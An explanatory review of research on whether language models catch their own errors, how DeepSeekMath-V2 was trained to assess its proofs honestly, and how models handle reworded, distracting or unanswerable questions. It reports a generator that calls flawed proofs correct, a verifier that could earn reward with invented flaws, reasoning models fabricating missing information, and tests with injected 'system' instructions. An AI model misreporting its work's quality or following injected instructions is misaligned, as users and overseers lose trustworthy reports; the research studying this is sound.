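In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, having another language model paraphrase the trace up to the point of interruption was the most consistently harmful change, more so than adding false statements or random characters. The paraphrase lowered accuracy even though it introduced no error, but accuracy usually stayed high.

The paraphrase seems to have reduced how often the model expressed doubt about its reasoning. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most of the other changes, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In the paraphrased text it was only 7%, and it stayed low, at 8%, in the sentences the model wrote afterward. For seven of the nine models, the trace also became 22% to 62% shorter.

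This suggests that doubt helps models recover, but the paraphrase also made the text shorter and more polished, which may have signalled that the solution was nearly finished. Traces that ended in a correct answer contained only slightly more doubt than traces that didn't.

Recovery can require a lot of extra reasoning. An inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the remaining reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model, while a wrong step usually added 9% to 32%. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew about fivefold after almost any interruption, including a valid step.

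### Planted errors and the model's own

Recovery from a planted error is only indirect evidence that a model can catch its own errors. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had already solved, so a model could succeed by ignoring the planted error and solving the problem again. A planted error also tends to clash with the text around it, while a model's own error fits its earlier reasoning. If that error comes from a misunderstanding, the model may repeat the misunderstanding when it rechecks its work.

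The few measurements on natural errors are much less encouraging. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8%, so they knew enough to catch at least that share of the errors they had left uncorrected. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or overlooked them again. Kang and colleagues' fine-tuned models also did poorly, moving from a wrong answer to a correct one only about one time in twenty.

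Reasoning models have become much better at finding mistakes when asked to. On a test of locating the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 82.7% on logical deduction and 64.3% on word sorting. GPT-4 scored 40.7% and 35.0%. But in this test the model is told to look for an error, and the reasoning isn't its own.

A model can also recover from a change to its reasoning without recognising that anyone has interfered. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces from four large open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and asked the models whether their trace had changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models did no better than that without a warning that edits were possible, and most did only modestly better with one. They often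 failed to notice that the second half of the trace was missing, or that another model had written all of it. They were also no better at detecting changes in their own traces than in those of other models.

When Napa and colleagues told the models that their reasoning had been edited and asked where, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 43% to 90% of cases on one set of questions. They almost never located a missing or paraphrased step. They seem to notice text that doesn't belong to the problem without keeping track of what they had written. The strongest commercial models might do better, but their interfaces don't let researchers edit the trace and have the model continue from it.

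## Training models to verify their own answers

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer, not for recognizing whether its answer is right. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek found that a model it had trained to write mathematical proofs tended to call them correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. DeepSeek then also rewarded the model for assessing its own proofs accurately. The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition where the best human score was 90. There is much less evidence that models can judge work with no clear standard of correctness. In an August 2026 test of choosing between research proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

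### What a reward for answers leaves out

Ordinary RLVR rewards only the final answer. If two attempts reach the same wrong answer, neither receives a reward, even if one says that a step looks doubtful and the other calls the answer certain. The training therefore doesn't favour the more accurate assessment. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, because the task is to show that a given statement is true.

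Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accept wrong proofs, including some with obvious flaws. They trained their own proof-writing model, the generator, using the scores that a separate model, the verifier, gave its proofs as the reward. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator could fix some of its mistakes after receiving the verifier's criticism, but its training had not rewarded honest assessments more than false ones.

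SCoRe, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, trains self-correction more directly. The model answers each problem twice, and training adds a reward bonus when the second answer improves on the first. A model could avoid correcting anything by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. To prevent this, an initial stage of training keeps the first answers close to the original model's while improving the second ones. The model never has to state whether it thinks an answer is right.

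### A verifier trained on expert scores

DeepSeek's training started from 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

The verifier learned from these scores through GRPO. It reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and predicts a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, its reward is

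$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that it keeps to the required format. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof earns 0.5, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

The verifier can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while describing a flaw that doesn't exist. Such criticism wouldn't help a generator improve its proof. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's written assessments too, and used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score backed by an invented flaw could earn nothing.

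On held-out proofs, the average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. Quality was measured with the meta-verifier, so part of the gain may come from assessments that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no better.

### A reward for honest self-assessment

Next, DeepSeek trained the generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it, in the same format that the verifier uses. The verifier scores the proof, and this score $s$ is also the standard for the generator's own score $s'$. The total reward for a correctly formatted response is

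$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the written self-assessment, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw, so $s = 0$. If the generator describes the flaw accurately and gives itself 0, it earns $0.76 \times 0 + 0.24 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.24$. If it submits the same proof and gives itself 1, the difference between the two scores is 1 and the reward is zero. The table shows the most that each combination can earn, with $m = 1$:

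| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rigorous) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Reporting honestly is the best choice in every row, but a correct proof always scores far higher than admitting a flaw. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing any flaws before giving its final response.

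The second term also lets the generator learn from problems it can't yet solve. If every proof in a group scores 0, a reward for the proof alone gives GRPO nothing to compare. With the second term, attempts where the generator acknowledges flaws in its proof get a higher reward than attempts where it doesn't, so it becomes more likely to acknowledge them.

However, the formula doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Suppose the generator assigns a 60% probability to its proof being rigorous and 40% to it being fatally flawed. If we ignore the meta-verifier, the average reward for score accuracy is 0.6 for claiming 1, 0.5 for claiming 0.5, and 0.4 for claiming 0, so the best strategy is to rate the proof as perfect despite considerable doubt.

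As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find and for experts to label. DeepSeek automated the labelling by having the verifier assess each new proof several times. The meta-verifier repeatedly reviewed every assessment that reported a flaw, and the flaw counted only if most reviews confirmed it. If enough confirmed assessments agreed on the lowest score, that score became the label. A proof with no confirmed flaw was labelled 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

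### Results from experts and from the model's own verifier

The final model both writes and checks proofs. Experts graded some of its results, while DeepSeek's verifier graded others:

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam 2024, a North American contest for undergraduates (12 problems) | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 (6 problems) | Experts | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points |
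| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 (6 problems) | Experts | 4 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of the points |
| IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) | Experts | Better than Google's DeepThink on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half |
| Problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league (91 problems) | DeepSeek's verifier | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics |
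| Problems proposed for IMO 2024 (31 problems) | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose as the model made up to seven revisions |

The expert grades are the stronger evidence. The comparison on the league problems is biased towards DeepSeek's model, because DeepSeek trained the generator to score well with this verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training.

The same concern applies to the gains from revision. In that experiment, the model wrote a proof, assessed it and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached eight attempts. It repeated this 32 times per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored well above the average. This shows that the generator learned to predict the verifier's scores. It is less certain whether experts would also consider the revised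 proofs better.

The three contest results required a much larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each of them 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its assessments, and wrote a revised proof for every pair, or 512 in all. The search ended after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check has a 5% chance of detecting a subtle flaw, at least one of 64 independent checks will detect it with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. But checks by the same model aren't fully independent, and repeating them doesn't help with a flaw the model can't detect.

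Shao and colleagues report that every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. These were the model's own mistakes, so the result is more relevant to self-verification than recovery from planted errors is. But the three contests have only 24 problems in total. The 2024 problems had also been public for about a year when DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included discussions of them.

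### Checking an answer in two directions

A similar loop can work without extra training. In *BiVerify*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to check a finished solution in two ways. The backward check substitutes the answer into the conditions of the original problem, which can catch a wrong answer without following a long argument. The forward check goes through the solution's main claims in order, stops at the first one that doesn't follow, and checks that the solution answers the whole question, so it can catch a missing case.

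In both checks, the model can use programs to do exact calculations and solve equations, but it makes the final judgement itself. If a check fails, the model revises either the solution or its method of checking. A revised solution has to pass both checks again.

Zou and colleagues tested this on 170 difficult competition problems with up to four checks per problem. The table compares it with Self-Refine, an older method in which a model revises its answer using its own feedback:

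| Model | Reasoning trace | First answer | Self-Refine | BiVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 44.1% | 50.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 88.8% | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 38.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | off | 22.9% | 39.4% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | on, low effort | 50.6% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 36.5% | 36.5% | 41.2% |
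| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on, low effort | 37.6% | 41.2% | 45.9% |

Average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%, but the largest gains came from models with their reasoning trace turned off. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, turning the trace on improved the first answer more than BiVerify did. With the trace on, BiVerify added no further improvement, while Self-Refine made the answers worse.

This is roughly what the average error rates predict. Across all the models, BiVerify corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.1% of the right ones. If a model's first answers are right with probability $p$, the expected change in accuracy is

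$$0.403\,(1 - p) - 0.041\,p.$$

At $p = 0.888$ this comes to less than one percentage point, or one or two problems out of 170. At about 91% it reaches zero, and above that the checks would do more harm than good. A checker therefore has to become more accurate as the model improves to remain useful. DeepSeek designed its alternating training to achieve this by retraining the verifier on the generator's hardest proofs.

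### The same mistake on the second attempt

Competition problems have definite answers and agreed standards of proof. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested self-correction on a more open task that still had strict rules. Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

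In half of the sessions, the models had to invent four new questions. In the other half, they had to find existing trick questions that weren't already in the test. Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them found that it broke a rule. The original model was then told which questions had failed, explained why they had failed, and tried again.

| Task | Valid questions at first | Valid questions after another attempt |
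|---|---|---|
| Invent new questions | 17% | 28% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 60% |

In 85% of the second attempts that failed, the model broke the same kind of rule as before. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. Still, the models were clearly not using their explanations to avoid the mistakes they had just described. Asking for a replacement worked about as well as giving the model its list of keywords or instructions, though giving it its full explanation worked slightly better. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

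In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially across a lake. It wrote that it mustn't copy from the test and that this riddle wasn't in it. But the riddle is one of the test's standard questions, and o4-mini chose it again on the second attempt. Weatherhead and colleagues note that language models can list the test's questions when asked, so o4-mini probably had the information it needed but didn't use it.

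The automatic judges may have rejected some valid questions, since they agreed only moderately with human graders. The models are also old by late 2026, and nobody had trained them to assess this kind of work. The experiment shows that general reasoning training hadn't taught these models to check compliance with an unfamiliar set of rules, even when they could state the rules.

### Judging research proposals

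For some work, even experts can't agree on what is correct. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

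The researchers' first judgements agreed with their colleagues' only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The final test therefore includes only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was highly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen answers in an estimated 77% of cases.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the models tested in August 2026, at 60%. Chance is 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so this result is only narrowly better than guessing. Every other model scored within the range expected from chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but more effort didn't consistently help the other models.

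Part of the difficulty is specific to the test. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question, and the rubric told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered it, but the models still did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

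The human judgements are also a weak standard. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposed research, so a model could be right to disagree with the experts and the test would still count this as an error.

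Models do much better when they can see the results of their experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding model runs it and reports the result, and the first model uses that result to design the next experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with 2.3 times less compute for experiments (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal isn't directly comparable with the test in which models compare two written proposals, because it measures a different skill and includes newer models. But an experiment can expose a bad idea even if the model was confident in it, and models get no such correction in the other test.

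### When Lean does the checking

In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can catch errors at every step. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and results it has already accepted. DeepSeek's verifier, by contrast, can still be wrong, although more checks can make its judgments more reliable.

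Because Lean rejects every flawed proof, a model's judgement of its own work matters far less, and overconfidence only wastes computing time. Training on final answers is unreliable because a model can earn a reward for a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning, and Lean prevents this. Shao and colleagues mention two early results with formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at IMO 2024, though it needed a great deal of computing. Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved in ordinary language.

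Judgement still matters for choosing which approach to try, and for translating the problem into Lean. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about negative numbers but mistakenly declares `x` a natural number, which can't be negative:

```
theorem wrong_translation (x : Nat) (h : x < 0) : x = 7 :=
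  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero x)
```

Lean accepts a one-line proof that every natural number below zero equals 7, because no such number exists. The statement is true but useless, and a person can catch this by reading the statement without checking the proof. A research proposal or a new test question usually cannot be written as a formal statement at all.

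## Reworded, altered and unanswerable questions

A competent solver can answer a question despite changed names or a typo, and can recognize when a question has no answer. Small language models from 2023 and 2024 often fail when only the wording or the numbers change. On school mathematics, reasoning models from 2025 mostly handle such changes, but they do less well when a question contains conflicting instructions. In an August 2026 test, the reasoning model o4-mini objected to fewer than one in ten questions with an impossible premise. Reasoning training also seems to make models less likely to say that a question can't be answered. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026; the most capable model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026.

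### One question under seven changes

Take this problem: "Mara buys 4 boxes of pencils. Each box holds 6 pencils. She gives 5 of these pencils to her brother. How many does she have left?" The answer is 19. Researchers have tested models on changes like these:

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| New name and numbers | Tomas buys 14 boxes of 36 pencils and gives away 25 | 479 |
| Rewording | "After buying four six-packs of pencils and handing five to her brother, how many does Mara still have?" | 19 |
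| Typos or odd formatting | "Mara buys 4 boxs of pencils. Each box hodls 6 pencils." | 19 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Her brother already owns 3 erasers." | 19 |
| Conflicting instruction | "Ignore the pencils she gives away." | 19, according to the tests |
| Missing information | The sentence about the size of a box is gone | Point out that the box size is missing |
| Impossible premise | "She gives 30 of these pencils to her brother." | Point out that she has only 24 |

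### GSM-Symbolic and the size of a real drop

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They tested 25 models, mostly open ones without reasoning training. The models generally did worse on the 5,000 new questions than on the 100 originals, and the researchers concluded that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

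A drop like this can also come from sampling noise, harder arithmetic or memorisation of the original questions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) recommends confidence intervals and hypothesis tests to rule out noise. Suppose a model can solve 90% of all questions of this kind. On a sample of 100 questions, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 100}$, or 3 points, so it could easily score anywhere from 84% to 96%. Testing on 5,000 variants reduces this error less than testing on 5,000 independent questions would, because 50 versions of one question tend to be easy or hard together.

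Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models and took this into account. They modelled the probability $P$ of a correct answer as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + u_t,$$

where $v$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, and $u_t$ is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each template. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the variants are harder for the model than the originals. They then drew 100 templates at random with replacement, fitted the formula again, and repeated this 2,000 times. An effect counted as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the fits gave $\beta_1$ the opposite sign.

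Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Twenty such tests would produce about one false positive, so some of the eight effects are probably real. The other 12 models may also have got slightly worse, since a test with 100 templates can easily miss a drop of a few points.

Harder arithmetic explains part of what remains. In the pencil problem, 14 × 36 − 25 requires the same method as 4 × 6 − 5 but has larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this difficulty by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, which gives 2.1 for Mara's pencils and 4.1 for Tomas's. They found that the GSM-Symbolic variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had said otherwise. When they added this measure to the formula, half of the eight effects were no longer significant. Five of the eight also disappeared under each of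 four other prompt formats, two of which had the model write a program to do the arithmetic.

If a model memorised the original question and its answer during training, its score on the original will be too high, and any new version will seem to hurt its performance. Comparing several new versions with each other avoids this problem.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on a very short problem. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none above 7, and gave each model at least 30 attempts at each.

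GPT-4, which has no reasoning training, solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. If a model has a 50% chance of success, its score over 30 attempts has a standard error of 9 points, so chance could explain a gap between 40% and 60% but not one between almost 0% and almost 100%. GPT-4's average of 48% does not show this difference. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models without reasoning training stayed below 40%.

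Three control problems kept the first sentence about Alice but replaced the question with how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed on the original did well on all three, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative because its answer is $M + 1$, the same as the original's. The models could read the numbers, understand the family and count Alice as a girl, but they didn't reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

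Memorisation can hide this weakness. The researchers published the problem in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved every version nearly every time. It still did badly on a similar, then-unpublished problem about Alice and Bob. To test whether leaked questions could cause this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed on the Alice and Bob problem.

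For reasoning models, the researchers therefore used newer variants, including one that replaces siblings with male and female friends. The table compares scores on this variant with scores on AIME 2024, the set of competition problems:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
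| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

Most of these models did far better than the largest models without reasoning training, which averaged below 20% on the newer variants. But R1 and other open reasoning models still solved some versions much more often than others. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with little variation, although their training data may have included similar problems. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the variants are closely related, so the results provide little evidence of how common such weaknesses are in other kinds of question.

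### Changing numbers automatically

Writing templates by hand limits how many questions researchers can alter. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. A language model turns a question into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The language model then proposes new numbers and the exact phrases to change, and the program edits the text and computes the new answer.

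In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 48/2 = 72. The altered version has 30 friends in April and "a fifth as many" in May, so the answer becomes 30 + 30/5 = 36. Such an edit can easily go wrong if a question mentions the same quantity twice and only one mention changes, because the text then no longer matches the computed answer. The researchers started with 1,885 GSM8K questions and kept 732 altered ones after strict checks.

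They tested two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights, as well as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which they don't classify:

| Model | 2,000 original questions | 732 altered questions | Drop reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

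The reported drops for R1 and Gemma 4 are too large because Barker and colleagues measured them from 100%. They started only from questions that gpt-oss-120b had solved, but R1 and Gemma 4 hadn't solved all of these. R1 solved 1,659 of the 2,000 original questions, so it scored at most 88.0% on the 1,885 starting questions. If the 732 questions are typical of that set, R1 lost at most about 7 points and Gemma 4 at most about 12. The losses could be larger if the checks favoured easy questions.

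The selection exaggerates the drop for gpt-oss-120b, because some of its successes on the originals were probably lucky and wouldn't all repeat on a second run. Answers that were cut off or unreadable also counted as wrong. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, all three models solved at least 96% of the altered questions. Changing the numbers therefore seems to cause these models some trouble on longer questions and very little on simple ones.

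### Rewording, typos and formatting

Some models can fail even when the numbers stay the same. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed either the names in a GSM8K question or the way it wrote its numbers, such as "60 percent" for "60%". They gave 677 pairs of questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no reasoning training, and counted how often a model solved the original but not the new version:

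| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These counts leave out questions that went from wrong to right, so they don't measure a fall in accuracy. If a model solves each version of a question independently with probability $p$, it goes from right to wrong in $p(1-p)$ of cases, which is at most 25%. The results for new names are near or below this limit and could come from unstable answers in general. The results for number formats are well above it, so the new formats made the questions harder for these models.

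Han and colleagues also looked for where in the network the answer goes wrong. They copied the network's internal values from its run on the original question into its run on the altered one, a layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen, so the failures have no common location that developers could fix. Attempts to repair the networks corrected at most 12.2% of the failures.

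Larger models also react to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in four ways. They introduced typos, extra spaces and split or merged words; put quotation marks or blank lines around the question; added phrases such as a persona or an emotional appeal; or had GPT-4o paraphrase it. The table shows the drop in percentage points under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests:

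| Model | Typos and spacing | Marks around the question | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The worst of several runs tends to fall below the original score by chance alone, so the smallest drops in the table may be noise. The models also had to reply with only an answer letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the table doesn't show how sensitive reasoning models are when they can write a full trace.

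Romanou and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning separately by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to think step by step about questions with typos, missing short words or extra spaces. Its answers became more accurate overall, but these changes to the questions still lowered accuracy by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the step-by-step prompt. They ran each condition only once, so even this small improvement is uncertain.

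They also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers three questions, each worded four ways. It gets the first right every time, the second never and the third twice. With right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0, the total variance is 0.25. The variance across wordings is 0.25 for the third question and zero for the other two, which averages 0.083, so wording accounts for a third of the total. In the real tests, wording accounted for about half in most of the open models and over a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares include any randomness between runs.

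Surface changes did less damage in a test where the models could work through easier questions. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic. A language model altered them in seven ways at up to five levels, and automatic checks left 4,473 tests. Of the four models tested, Golsefid classes only o4-mini as a reasoning model. The scores below give more weight to questions whose text changed more:

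| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Unneeded background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

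Rewording, typos and formatting changes hardly affected the two stronger models. Renaming the actions in a planning problem can hurt performance far more, probably because a model has to keep track of the new meanings throughout the plan.

### Irrelevant sentences

In the most widely quoted result of *GSM-Symbolic*, adding a sentence that contained a number but shouldn't have affected the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The Apple researchers took this as strong evidence against genuine reasoning.

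*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of the experiment on GPT-4o and two newer models with reasoning training, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its altered questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new distracting sentences for 945 questions. With all of them included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

But many of these sentences weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, a later review counted three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the player's total. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. One of these was about a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a question about a smaller order. On these 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

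With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a drop of a few points, but not a 30-point drop. When a second model applied a looser standard and kept 36% of the sentences, the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The strict selection may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. But the drop disappeared even for GPT-4o, the model from the original study, so better models can't explain the change. Much of the original effect probably came from models reasonably using information that the question appeared to offer.

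Irrelevant sentences distract some weaker models. In Golsefid's tests, which added sentences that a language model judged irrelevant, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, while o4-mini's fell by about one point.

### Conflicting instructions

Golsefid also added instructions that conflict with the question, at five levels of strength. The mildest only suggest another approach, with words such as "perhaps". Stronger ones hint at a wrong operation or tell the model to disregard something. The strongest are worded as if they came from the system or an administrator. Every model eventually fell below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. GPT-4o mini did so at the second level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at the fifth.

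This may not always be a failure. If someone asks how many pencils Mara has left and then adds "ignore the pencils she gives away", 24 is a sensible reply. The model may have solved the problem correctly and followed the instruction. The test counts any answer other than the original one as wrong, so it can't distinguish a model that followed the instruction from one that was confused by it. Ignoring the instruction is more clearly right when the instruction comes from someone other than the user, for example in a document the model is reading. Golsefid's tests put everything in one message, so the source of the instruction is unclear.

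### Questions that can't be answered

Sometimes a model should not answer a question. If someone asks how many tablets to give a dog and the dose depends on the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight. Researchers call this abstention, a term that covers asking for missing information, pointing out a false premise and saying "I don't know".

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones for comparison. They made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question. Others had a false premise or no known answer. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched people's in 88% of a sample.

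Comparing two reasoning models with the models they came from helps isolate the effect of reasoning training. The pairs were R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. Their abstention was also worse in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised, and they often invented the missing information. Giving s1.1 more tokens to reason with raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

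RLVR could make models less likely to abstain. If every training question has an answer, a response that says "this can't be answered" never earns a reward, while a guess sometimes does. Whenever a guess succeeds, GRPO makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in Tülu 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training, where abstention got worse after the RLVR stage. However, the two reasoning models in their main comparison learned from other models' traces through supervised fine-tuning, so rewards could have affected them only indirectly.

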